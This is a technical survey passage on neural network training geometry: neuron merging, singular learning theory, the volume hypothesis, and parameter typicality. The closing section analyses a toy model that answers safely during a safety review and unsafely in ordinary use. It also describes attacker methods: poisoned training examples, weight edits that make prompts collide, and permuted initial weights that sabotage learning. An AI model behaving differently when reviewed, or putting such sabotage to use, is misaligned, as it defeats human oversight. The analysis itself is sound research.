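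Chen and colleagues looked for identical neurons in two image classifiers. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes, for 100,000 steps, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, for a million steps. They used GELU in place of ReLU, whose additional symmetry could enlarge the invariant sets. For two neurons with weight vectors wᵢ and wⱼ, they computed

2‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²/(‖wᵢ‖² + ‖wⱼ‖²),

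which is 0 for identical neurons and about 2 for unrelated ones. Some layers barely changed, but in others many pairs moved from about 2 to near 0 and formed large clusters. Neurons with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, as they would near an invariant set.

To count the independent neurons in a layer, Chen and colleagues first removed those with weights below 10 per cent of the layer's largest norm. They then counted each group of nearly identical neurons as one neuron. The paper describes the limit for "nearly identical" both as a value of 0.1 in the formula above and as a distance of 10 per cent of the neurons' norms. These limits differ because the formula squares the distance, so a value of 0.1 allows two neurons of equal norm to differ by 32 per cent of that norm. Unrelated neurons differ by about 141 per cent, so neurons within either limit are unusually close,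 but they need not be exactly equal.

Larger step sizes generally left fewer independent neurons after 100,000 steps. In VGG-16, the proportion of independent neurons fell sharply where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, which suggests that training used little of the extra capacity.

The number of independent neurons also fell as training at a step size of 0.1 continued from 10,000 to 40,000 steps, although the training loss and test accuracy had already levelled off. After Chen and colleagues lowered the step size to 0.01, the networks that had spent longer at 0.1 reached higher test accuracy. In their explanation, the long noisy phase removes neurons that would otherwise have fitted chance patterns in the training data.

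The number of independent neurons changed irregularly with batch size. This was unexpected, because the noise in the continuous-time approximation depends on the step size divided by the batch size, so smaller batches should act like larger steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause may be random changes to the training images, or using every image once before repeating any.

### Separating noise from weight decay

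Weight decay could explain part of these results. All the image runs used a decay strength of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9, and this momentum makes the effective step size about ten times larger. If the loss didn't keep two neurons apart, weight decay alone would shrink their difference by a factor of e⁵⁰ in 100,000 steps at a step size of 0.1, but only by e⁵ at a step size of 0.01. Comparing step sizes over a fixed number of steps therefore also means comparing different amounts of total weight decay. Changing the batch size doesn't change the total decay, which may be why batch size had no simple effect.

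Chen and colleagues also varied the noise while keeping weight decay fixed, by giving some of the training images random wrong labels. Networks trained with more label noise had fewer independent neurons. This supports their account, but wrong labels also weaken the signal that keeps neurons apart, which makes it easier for weight decay to merge them.

Ziyin made a more direct comparison by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay. With weight decay of 0.001, neurons near the output formed blocks that responded almost identically to images. Without it, such blocks were rare. Ziyin attributes this to the fact that projecting any point onto a mirror reduces its norm. For example, replacing two neurons u and v with two copies of their average lowers the sum of squared weights by ½‖u − v‖², so strong enough decay favours identical neurons.

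In simpler models, gradient noise drew parameters towards special sets even without weight decay. Ziyin trained a product of two 200×200 matrices on one example at a time, and the product had lower rank when the noise was stronger. After Ziyin added the identity matrix to each factor, which removes the rotation symmetry, the product always kept full rank. In the image classifiers, however, weight decay probably caused much of the movement towards special sets.

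### Neurons that stay close without merging

The theorem of Zhao and colleagues does not use the continuous-time approximation. They study two ReLU neurons without biases, with inputs from a disc in the plane. On the first task, training makes both neurons point in the same direction. The second task rewards neurons that point in opposite directions. Each neuron is active on half of the disc, so if the angle between the neurons is δ, exactly one of them is active on a fraction δ/π of the inputs.

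Only these inputs can push the neurons apart. On all others, both neurons are on or both are off and they receive the same linear update, so weight decay slowly brings them together. If γ is the decay strength and b the batch size, the expected number of future training inputs that turn on only one of the neurons is about bδ/(πγη), unless one of those inputs first separates them.

In one simulation, Zhao and colleagues used b = 16, η = 0.001 and γ = 0.05, and trained on the first task for 400,000 steps. Weight decay over those steps shrinks the angle by a factor of about e²⁰, or 500 million. If the angle started near 1, the expected number of inputs on which the neurons disagree during the second task is about 0.0002. From the same parameters, full-gradient descent separated the neurons and learned the second task. In four runs of stochastic gradient descent, the neurons never disagreed on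 a sampled input, and training made almost no progress.

The theorem gives conditions under which this failure lasts, with high probability, for a time that grows exponentially with 1/η. The training time T on the first task must be long, because for fixed T, small enough steps let the neurons separate. The result also depends on weight decay, because without it the angle shrinks only in proportion to 1/T. The two neurons never become exactly proportional, so the trained parameters are still generic. But for any realistic amount of further training, the network behaves as if it had a single neuron.

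### Tests on transformers

Few studies have tested these effects on transformers. Ziyin trained tiny transformers with one or two attention layers on a regression task and found that stronger weight decay lowered the rank of the query and key matrices together, as expected from their shared symmetry. These runs used the whole training set at every step, so they had no batch noise and tested only the effect of weight decay.

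Ramachandran and Sra state conditions under which noise can trap parameters when the optimiser is Adam or AdamW, and measure them in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic. They report that weight decay in AdamW also drives groups of neurons to merge. Modular arithmetic is a small artificial task, so the result does not establish how often neurons merge in a large language model.

Merging neurons would not by itself make prompts collide, because a transformer with some identical neurons is equivalent to a narrower one, to which the injectivity theorem also applies. The parameters that cause collisions therefore have measure zero even within the set of transformers with identical neurons. Von Strauss adds that permuting neurons or attention heads cannot create or remove a collision. Parameter settings that are equivalent in this way are therefore either all injective or all non-injective.

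### Removing the symmetry

*Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2024) proposes a way to remove mirror symmetries. The method draws a random vector θ₀ before training, keeps it fixed, and minimises ℓ(θ + θ₀) + γ‖θ‖². This is equivalent to ordinary training with weight decay that pulls the network's weights, θ + θ₀, towards θ₀ instead of zero. In the two-weight network, a penalty of γ((a − 0.01)² + (b + 0.02)²) generally changes when a and b are swapped. Without weight decay, the random vector would have no effect, because it would only shift the coordinates.

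The proof is a genericity argument. If the original loss has countably many reflection symmetries and meets a mild condition that rules out cases such as linear losses, a symmetry can survive only if part of θ₀ equals one of countably many exceptional vectors. This has probability zero when θ₀ is Gaussian. Rotation symmetries, such as those in attention layers, contain uncountably many reflections, so for them the method also needs a slightly different decay strength for each parameter.

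The force that pushes parameters off a former mirror is proportional to γ and to the size of θ₀, so it can be weak. Ziyin and colleagues recommend a θ₀ of about 1 per cent of the usual initial scale. In a network that started with many identical neurons, ordinary training stayed trapped, while training with this method reached the same loss as training from a normal start.

They also tested ResNet-18 with a self-supervised method, which learns from images without labels. In ordinary training, 70 per cent of the eigenvalues that describe the variation in the learned features were close to zero, compared with none when the random vector was used. The vector raised the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the last layer from 22.2 to as much as 32.5 per cent, while a classifier that used the layer before it scored about 46 per cent with or without the vector. According to the paper, symmetry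 explains about half of the gap between the two layers, though the share is nearer 40 per cent by these figures. On standard CIFAR-10 training, a small random vector did not clearly change accuracy, so symmetry did not seem to limit that network's performance. Ziyin and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

### When a function determines its parameters

Symmetry also limits how much we can infer about a network's parameters from the function it computes. In the small networks d + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ), permuting the neurons leaves the function unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of one neuron's aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ together. Sussmann proved in 1992 that, outside an exceptional set, no other parameters give the same function. The function then *identifies* the parameters up to these symmetries, which give exactly 2ᵏk! equivalent settings for k neurons, or 48 for three.

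The exceptional set consists of the *reducible* networks described earlier, which could lose a neuron without changing their output. It includes networks with identical or vanished neurons. On this set, a line of parameter settings can give the same function, for example when only the sum of two neurons' outgoing weights matters.

Some reducible networks lie outside the invariant sets described above. For example, two neurons with equal incoming weights and biases but different outgoing weights usually have different incoming weights after the next step, because the gradient for each incoming weight is proportional to the neuron's outgoing weight.

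After a finite run from a random start, Sussmann's theorem still applies with probability one, but it may be of little use if training has brought neurons close together. If the incoming weights of two neurons differ by 10⁻⁶, raising one outgoing weight by 0.01 and lowering the other by 0.01 changes the output by only about 10⁻⁸ for inputs of ordinary size. Recovering the outgoing weights to two decimal places would then require measuring the output to about eight decimal places.

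### Degenerate points in Bayesian learning

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* studies such reducible networks because they can dominate Bayesian learning despite having measure zero. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over parameters. After n training examples, it multiplies the prior density at each setting w by e^(−nL(w)), where L is the average loss, and rescales the result to get the posterior distribution. A region's posterior probability therefore depends on how much volume in it has near-minimum loss.

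For a single parameter w, the loss w² is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2), and the loss w⁴ is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/4). For ε = 10⁻⁸, these intervals have lengths 0.0002 and 0.02, so the flatter minimum, that of w⁴, has 100 times as much nearly optimal volume. If a loss had one minimum of each shape and the prior density were the same at both, the posterior probability near the flatter one would be about 100 times as large after 100 million examples.

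Near a minimum, the volume of parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum value by less than ε shrinks like ε^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is called the *local learning coefficient*. It is ½ for the loss w² and ¼ for w⁴. An ordinary minimum in d parameters, with positive curvature in every direction, has λ = d/2. Degenerate minima have smaller coefficients, and the posterior probability near a minimum falls roughly as n^(−λ), where n is the number of training examples.

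A degenerate point can lose this advantage if it fits the data worse. A loss difference of ΔL changes the posterior by a factor of e^(nΔL), which eventually outweighs any power of n. So the posterior favours the more degenerate of two solutions that fit equally well, but with more data it can favour a less degenerate solution that fits better.

In the two-weight network with a desired output of 0, the loss is ½a²b², so all points on both axes are equally good solutions. The valley around each axis has a nearly constant width away from the origin, but it widens towards the crossing. With a uniform prior on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, about 53 per cent of the posterior probability after 100 million examples lies where both weights are below 0.1 in absolute value. That region covers 1 per cent of the square. As the number of examples grows, the share approaches 100 per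 cent for any fixed square around the origin, however small. The origin itself has probability zero because the posterior has a density.

Gradient descent doesn't sample from the posterior, so this result doesn't determine where training ends. But the coefficient can still describe the loss around a trained network. To estimate it, researchers sample parameters near the trained ones with probability proportional to e^(−nβL(w)), where β is a positive constant, and multiply the average increase in loss by nβ. For the loss w², the average increase is 1/(2nβ), and for w⁴ it is 1/(4nβ), so the method gives the correct coefficients, ½ and ¼.

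Lau and colleagues introduced an estimator of this sort in 2023 and tested it on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. In 2024 Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient during the training of two small transformers, one of them a language model. The estimate rose or fell over distinct periods of training, which coincided with changes in the models' internal structure and behaviour.

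Such estimates do not distinguish exact degeneracy from near degeneracy. The loss w⁴ + 10⁻¹²w² has a coefficient of ½, because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. Sampling at distances of around 0.01 from zero would give an estimate of about ¼, because the quadratic term is negligible there. A low estimate is therefore evidence that training ended near a degenerate set. This is consistent with the theorem that training has probability zero of ending exactly on such a set.

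## Is a trained network typical of the networks that fit the same data?

A network can lie outside every null set we care about and still be very unusual. If only one in a billion of the parameter settings that fit a training set also did well on new data, training might find such a setting every time. To call a trained network *typical*, we have to show that it resembles most of the settings that fit the same data, where "most" is measured by the initialisation distribution.

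We can make the question precise by drawing parameters from the initialisation law and keeping only the draws that fit the data. The draws we keep follow a Bayesian posterior whose prior is the initialisation law. The *volume hypothesis* is that most of this posterior probability belongs to networks that *generalise*, meaning they also do well on new data. If it is true, gradient descent only has to find some network that fits. The rival explanation is that gradient descent has an *implicit bias* towards unusually good networks among the many that fit.

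A direct test is *guess and check*, which draws random sets of parameters until one fits the training data. That set is an exact sample from the posterior. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) introduced the name *guess and check*.

### An example with one neuron

Suppose a neuron outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ and x₂ are each −1 or 1, and the two weights and the bias are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. The four possible input pairs give 16 functions from pairs to signs. If |b| is greater than |w₁| + |w₂|, the output is constant. If |w₁| is greater than |w₂| + |b|, the output copies x₁ or reverses it, and likewise for w₂ and x₂. In all other cases, one of the four input pairs gets a different output from the other three, as in AND and OR.

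The six functions that are constant, copy one input or reverse one input each have a probability of about 10.8 per cent. The eight functions like AND and OR have about 4.4 per cent each. The last two, which test whether the inputs are equal or different, have probability zero.

Now suppose the training data give the output 1 for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output −1 for (−1, 1). Two functions fit these data: one copies x₁ and so gives −1 on the remaining input, (−1, −1), and the other gives 1 there. Guess and check takes 6.6 draws on average and ends with the copying function 71 per cent of the time.

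Whether this is good generalisation depends on the true label of the fourth input. If that label is 1, the typical network is wrong. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out more generally that a training set alone doesn't determine which networks generalise. They therefore treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of random networks to compute simple functions, which helps when the true function is also simple.

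### The simplicity bias of random networks

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied this bias in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Their parameter-function map takes each parameter setting to the function the network computes with it. Many settings lead to the same function, and the number varies enormously from one function to another. They use algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of its shortest description. They argue that if such a map is biased, a function's probability has an upper limit that falls exponentially as the function's complexity increases. The theory doesn't prove that a bias exists, so the case for it in neural networks also depends on experiments.

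The bias also depends on how we draw the weights. As Pakman and colleagues report, Mingard and colleagues showed in 2025 that moving random networks towards a "chaotic" regime weakens the bias and harms generalisation.

A bias in random networks would explain little about trained networks if gradient descent did not share it. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues repeatedly trained networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its variants until they made no errors on the training set. The researchers compared their estimate of how often training reached each function with the function's posterior probability. The two correlated well, and a tiny fraction of high-probability functions accounted for most training results. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD "behaves to first order like a Bayesian optimiser".

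That conclusion allows for substantial second-order differences. When probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, two lists of them can correlate closely even if individual entries differ tenfold. Peleg and Hein (2024) also object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the approximation behind the comparison requires infinitely wide networks.

### Guess and check on images

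Guess and check avoids that approximation, but it is feasible only for tiny training sets. If a random network's labels for images in two classes were like independent coin tosses, it would fit 16 images once in 65,536 draws on average, and 32 images once in 4.3 billion. With 60,000 images in ten equally likely classes, the probability would be 10^−60,000. Simplicity bias can raise these probabilities, but the number of draws needed still grows exponentially with the number of images. Peleg and Hein therefore stopped at 32 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and 24 images from CIFAR-10.

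Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check generalised about as well as SGD on tasks of this size. Peleg and Hein traced the result to the initialisation. With each method, they produced 2,000 copies of LeNet, an early image network, that all fitted the same 16 images of zeros and sevens. When the initial weights were uniform between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8 per cent. With a standard initialisation, which adjusts the scale of the weights to the size of each layer, SGD averaged 96.3 per cent, while the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed.

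The scale of the weights affects SGD but not guess and check. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights of a layer doubles the output scores but leaves the predicted class the same, so guess and check accepts the same draws. In SGD, large weights produce large scores, so as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss is close to zero, the gradient almost vanishes, and training practically stops.

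Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. The better networks must therefore occupy a small part of the parameter volume that fits the training data.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of three kinds of network, with digits and with CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships. Wider networks did better under SGD, while guess and check stayed about the same, so the benefit of width came from SGD. With more layers, guess and check did worse, and SGD did worse or stayed the same. They attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, but only for training sets this small.

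One possible reason for SGD's advantage is that it keeps training after the network classifies every training image correctly, which moves the decision boundary away from those images. Guess and check stops at the first network without errors, even if the boundary is very close to some of the images. Chiang and colleagues tried to control for this by dividing each network's scores by the product of its layers' norms, then comparing networks with similar losses. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how fast the scores change with the input, the apparent effect of width on guess and check reversed. They therefore used average test accuracy for their main comparisons, since it needs no such correction. But when they stopped SGD after one epoch, which gave it losses similar to those of guess and check, SGD was still more accurate at equal loss.

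### Larger training sets

Another way to test the volume hypothesis is to measure the volumes directly. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) did this for a small network that separates points on spirals. Among parameter settings with no training errors, those with the most volume had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth. Pakman and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same in many larger examples, where typical networks did at least as well as those trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one of their examples, the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

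Pakman and colleagues suspected that these results differed from those of Peleg and Hein because the training sets were larger. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, so volume is the number of weight settings. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics that moves between settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and uses it to favour rarer combinations. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimate gives their relative volumes. The longest run took 645 hours.

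The test accuracies below are percentages for the smallest of the three networks. The typical network is at the peak of the volume distribution among networks with no training errors. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing images.

| Dataset | Training images | Typical network | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 |
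| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The gap on MNIST shrinks from 30 points to 13.5, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent generally matters less as the training set grows. One exception is the deeper network on MNIST, where the gap rises from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 training images.

The gap also shrinks partly because both accuracies are rising towards 100 per cent. If we compare error rates instead, the typical network on MNIST made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. For the other two networks, the ratio also rose on MNIST and fell on Fashion-MNIST. So the experiments support the reconciliation on Fashion-MNIST, but on MNIST the answer depends on whether we measure the advantage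 by the gap in accuracy or the ratio of error rates.

### When a small network could have produced the labels

There is a theoretical reason to expect typical networks to improve with more data. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) assume that some narrow network, the *teacher*, labels every input correctly. Let p be the probability that a wider network with random weights, the *student*, computes the same function as the teacher.

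Guess and check stops at the latest when it draws such a student, which takes about 1/p draws. Each draw is independent of the training data. A network that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is below e^(−εN). By the union bound, the chance that any of the 1/p draws is this bad and still fits is at most about e^(−εN)/p. The exact theorem guarantees an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if N is greater than

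(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε.

To bound p, Buzaglo and colleagues restrict each weight to Q possible values, one of which is zero. Suppose the student has 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and no biases, the teacher has two hidden neurons, and Q is 16. The student equals the teacher if two of its hidden neurons have the same incoming and outgoing weights as the teacher's two, and the outgoing weights of its other 98 are zero. The incoming weights of those 98 can be anything. This fixes only 20 incoming and 100 outgoing weights out of 1,100, so p is at least 16⁻¹²⁰. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 3,440 examples are enough, while a bound that counted all 1,100 weights would require about 30,500.

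With 10,000 examples, the theorem implies that at most about 10⁻⁴⁸ of the networks that fit the data have an error above 10 per cent. This holds for all but an equally small fraction of training sets. Networks with errors that high still exist, and an optimiser could in principle find one.

For real data, nobody knows how small a perfect teacher could be. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate how small it would have to be for the theorem to guarantee ResNet-18's 30 per cent error on ImageNet. The answer is an eighth of the network's channels, or about 241,000 parameters, but they can't check whether a perfect teacher of that size exists.

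The proof counts students with outgoing weights of exactly zero. If the weights have a density, these students form a null set, so p is zero and the argument fails. Buzaglo and colleagues prove a version for two-layer networks with continuous weights, but it requires the training inputs to be at least a minimum angle away from the boundaries where the teacher's neurons change sign.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extend the theorem to continuous weights in ReLU networks of any depth. They turn the extra neurons off with strongly negative biases instead of zero outgoing weights. A neuron that outputs zero on every input can have any outgoing weights, and its bias can vary a little without turning it on. The copied weights can also vary slightly if the teacher tolerates small changes. The resulting set of students has positive volume.

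For a teacher of width w and depth d, a student of width W and depth D, and n examples, a typical student that fits the examples errs by more than a chosen tolerance on at most a fraction wdWD/n of inputs, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The student has about W²D parameters, so the numerator is the parameter count with one factor of W replaced by wd.

Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels, which the student must fit too. If a fraction ε of labels is wrong, the bound is roughly Wε. For a network 100 neurons wide with 1 per cent wrong labels, the bound is already 1, so it guarantees nothing.

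### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

In one simplified setting, typical solutions are provably worse than those found by gradient descent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies the recovery of an unknown matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. Recovery is possible because the matrix has low rank. The learner represents its answer as a product of d weight matrices, W_d⋯W₁, optionally with an activation function between them. The width k, which is the inner dimension of the product, is large enough to allow answers of any rank.

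For example, suppose we know a 2×2 matrix has top row (1, 2) and its bottom row starts with 3. If the matrix has rank one, its determinant is zero, so the missing entry must be 6. But a learner can fit the three known entries with any value in the fourth place.

Each entry in a product of two random matrices is a sum of k independent terms. By the central limit theorem, the entries together approach independent Gaussian variables as the width k grows. In that limit, requiring three of them to be close to 1, 2 and 3 doesn't change the distribution of the fourth, so guess and check fills it with a random number centred on zero.

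Alexander and colleagues prove this for any fixed depth and any set of measurements, either with no activation function or with one that satisfies σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as tanh or sine. They measure generalisation by the error on combinations of entries that are perpendicular to all the measurements. As the width grows, the probability that a product that fits the data generalises approaches the probability that a random product drawn without using the data generalises. For Gaussian weights, the difference is at most of order 1/√k.

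Depth has the opposite effect. When we multiply many random matrices, the largest singular value of the product outgrows the others. For 2×2 Gaussian matrices, the ratio of the two singular values roughly doubles with each added matrix, so a product of 20 matrices typically has a ratio of around a million. A deep random product is therefore close to rank one, and in the example any such product that fits the three known entries has a fourth entry close to 6.

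The theorem about depth is more restrictive. The unknown matrix must have rank one and norm one, there must be no activation function, and each random product is rescaled to norm one. The measurements must also roughly preserve the norm of every matrix of rank two or less, which measuring three single entries does not do. Under these conditions, the probability that a fitting product fails to generalise is at most of order 1/d, because random products become less likely to be far from rank one as depth grows, while their probability of fitting the data does not shrink.

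For gradient descent, Alexander and colleagues use an earlier theorem about products of two matrices without an activation function. If the starting weights are small enough and the measurements meet a similar condition, gradient descent approximately recovers the matrix with a probability that approaches one as the width grows. In this case, guess and check is provably worse than gradient descent.

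They also compared the methods on 5×5 matrices of rank one, with 15 measurements. With two factors, guess and check got worse as the width grew, until it did no better than an untrained random product. With a width of five, it improved as they increased the depth to ten, and its results approached those of gradient descent. Gradient descent generalised well throughout, though less well with Leaky ReLU, an activation function the theorems don't cover.

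The comparison uses different weight distributions for the two methods. The theorem on gradient descent requires an initial variance of at most order k^(−27/2), or about 10⁻²⁷ for a width of k = 100, while guess and check draws its weights at an ordinary scale. So gradient descent from tiny weights generalises better than a typical solution drawn from much larger ones. The theorem about width also fixes in advance how closely the product must fit the data, so Alexander and colleagues do not rule out that, at any given width, a strict enough requirement would make guess and check generalise.

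Alexander and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Buzaglo and colleagues. In the narrow-teacher theorem, the number of examples needed grows with the student's width. In the example above, raising the width from 100 to 1,000 raises the number needed from about 3,440 to about 28,400. Alexander and colleagues keep the number of measurements fixed while the width grows, so any guarantee of that kind would eventually fail.

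### The volume around a trained network

Guess and check is infeasible for large networks, but we can estimate the probability that it would find a particular network. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, define the *local volume* of a trained network as the probability that a random initialisation lands in a region around it where networks behave almost identically. This volume is measured at a fixed tolerance for differences in behaviour, whereas the local learning coefficient describes how such a volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero.

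They measure the difference in behaviour by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same output probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different. From the trained parameters, they move in a random direction until the average divergence exceeds 0.01, and record the distance r. In n dimensions, the ordinary volume of the region is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. This volume can be infinite, for example when changing the weights attached to a pixel that is always blank has no effect, so they adapt the formula to the probability distribution used to initialise the parameters.

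With any realistic number of sampled directions, the estimate is almost certainly far too low. Suppose the region is a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid that extends 10 units along half of its axes and 0.1 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 1. A random direction mixes all the axes, so the short ones limit the distance to the boundary to about 0.14. The estimate is then 0.14¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰, of the true volume. To reduce the error, Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often, using the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already keeps. The probability of overestimating by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^−m, so they treat the result as a lower bound.

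For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000. Specifying an event that rare takes about 1.2 billion bits, while storing all the weights as 32-bit numbers takes about 1 billion. So either the true probability is much larger than the estimate, or many trained weights lie far in the tails of the initialisation distribution.

A tiny local volume is not evidence that a network is atypical, because every other network that fits equally well may have a tiny volume too. The volume hypothesis is about relative volumes, so Scherlis and Belrose compared two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, one trained normally and one "poisoned" by also rewarding bad answers on a separate set of images. Both had a low training loss, but the poisoned network generalised worse and had a smaller local volume by the end of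 training. This agrees with the volume hypothesis. However, the comparison uses lower bounds on the local volumes of two individual networks, and a class of networks could also have a larger total volume because it occupies more separate regions of parameter space.

Scherlis and Belrose write the probability that training ends in a set A of parameters as the initial probability of A multiplied by the average density in A of the trained parameters, relative to the initialisation distribution. The odds between good and bad networks are therefore the ratio of their volumes, measured by initial probability, times the ratio of their average densities. The volumes alone give the odds only if the average densities are equal.

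If training starts from a Gaussian distribution, this relative density exists after any finite number of non-singular steps, but it can become enormous. If training raised the density around good and bad networks by the same factor, the odds of ending at a good one would depend only on their volumes. But a small difference between the two factors could outweigh an enormous difference in volume.

Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false. With the loss ½λθ², the posterior keeps a fixed spread around zero, while gradient descent with a small step size shrinks the distribution of parameters towards zero at every step. They consider it more plausible that training reaches each low-loss region with a probability proportional to its volume. They leave a direct test to future work, which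 would measure the volume of the starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour.

### What "typical" depends on

In the example with one neuron, setting the bias to zero instead of drawing it at random would leave only the four functions that copy or reverse an input. Guess and check would then produce the copying function every time, up from 71 per cent of the time. Drawing the bias from a distribution with a large variance would make constant functions the most common.

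If we chose uniformly among the functions instead of the parameters, the two functions that fit would be equally likely, and the training data would give no evidence about the fourth input. The volumes can also differ between parameterisations of the same functions. Buzaglo and colleagues give each neuron an extra multiplier, which turns the neuron off when it is zero. Between two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, with a teacher that has 10 in each, this lowers the number of constrained parameters in their bound from 10,010 to 2,100. Arguments that estimate the chance of a scheming AI by counting the networks that would scheme also depend on whether we choose uniformly among functions or parameters, and on the parameterisation.

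The answer also depends on how we define "fit". In the two-weight network with output abx, an exact fit requires ab = 1, which has probability zero under the initialisation law, so we must allow some error. If we accept every setting with |ab − 1| below a small tolerance, the accepted band around the curve ab = 1 has a width proportional to 1/√(a² + b²). The band is about 3.5 times as wide at (1, 1) as at (5, 0.2), so this rule favours flatter solutions. If we instead accept every point within a fixed distance of the curve, the band has the same width everywhere and the preference disappears.

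A trained network can also be typical in one property and unusual in another. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) uses modular arithmetic to compare AdamW-trained networks with *high-entropy* networks, which are sampled from the regions of parameter space with the most volume. Both groups had almost perfect test accuracy. After both had memorised additional noisy data, the high-entropy networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75 per cent. The high-entropy networks also had weight matrices of higher effective rank, both before and after the noise, though AdamW's weight decay may explain part of the difference in rank.

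## Can genericity rule out an adversarial arrangement of the parameters?

Gradient descent updates the parameters using only the gradient of the loss. If the loss does not depend on a test that a reviewer later applies, the updates cannot be aimed at passing or defeating that test. This is the main reason for treating trained parameters as if nobody had arranged them.

Suppose a model has two weights, w and b, and one input, t, which is 1 during a safety review and 0 in ordinary use. The model gives a safe answer with probability s(wt + b), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training covers only the review, with the loss −ln s(w + b), and stops at w + b = 5, where 99.3 per cent of answers in the review are safe. Eleven per cent of the pairs (w, b) with both weights between −10 and 10 and w + b ≥ 5 have a negative b, so they give mostly unsafe answers in ordinary use.

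Training does much better than this count suggests. The two components of the gradient are equal, so w and b rise by the same amount, and b ends up negative only if w started more than 5 above b. With a standard Gaussian initialisation, that happens in about 1 run in 5,000.

The bad settings fill a region with positive area, so a theorem about null sets cannot exclude them. The low figure therefore does not follow from the final weights having a density. We get it by following the training run, and it holds only for this loss, this initialization and these updates.

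### Choosing from a continuum

The theorem for finite runs holds for any choice from a countable list, but its conclusion can fail when the choice is from a continuum, as when a tuned step size put the two-weight network on an axis. Tuning the step size can also make two weights equal: from (0.7, 0.3) with gradient (1, −1), a step of size η = 0.2 makes both exactly 0.5. Choosing from 1,000 evenly spaced step sizes between 0 and 1 almost never makes the weights exactly equal from a random start, but in this example it can bring them within 0.001 of each other.

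An attacker who can tune only the step size has one free number, which can satisfy only one equation. Making two 500-weight neurons identical requires satisfying 500 equations, so the attacker will almost never succeed.

Real-valued training data give an attacker far more freedom. In linear regression with the loss ½(w·x − y)², a single example can move the weights from w to any point w* in one step. The attacker sets x = w − w* and y = w·x − 1/η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the input (0.2, −0.2) and the desired output −9.92 take the weights from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.5).

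An attacker who writes all the training text, even while watching the parameters, has probability zero of making two prompts produce exactly the same state. This follows from the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, because there are only countably many sequences of tokens. The attacker may still bring two prompts' states close together. Someone who can edit the weights directly can create an exact collision. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest making two position vectors equal and tuning the other weights to suppress any other information about position.

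### Permuted starting weights

An attacker can seriously damage a network without placing its parameters in a null set. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, sabotaged networks just by reordering their random initial weights.

The attack works on two consecutive ReLU layers with positive inputs. The attacker moves the smaller half of the weights, which are mostly negative, into the upper rows of the first weight matrix, so the neurons in those rows almost always output zero. In the second matrix, the attacker puts the large weights where they multiply these zeros and the small weights where they multiply the remaining positive outputs. The sums entering the second layer's ReLUs are then mostly negative, so its neurons also output zero and the network cannot learn.

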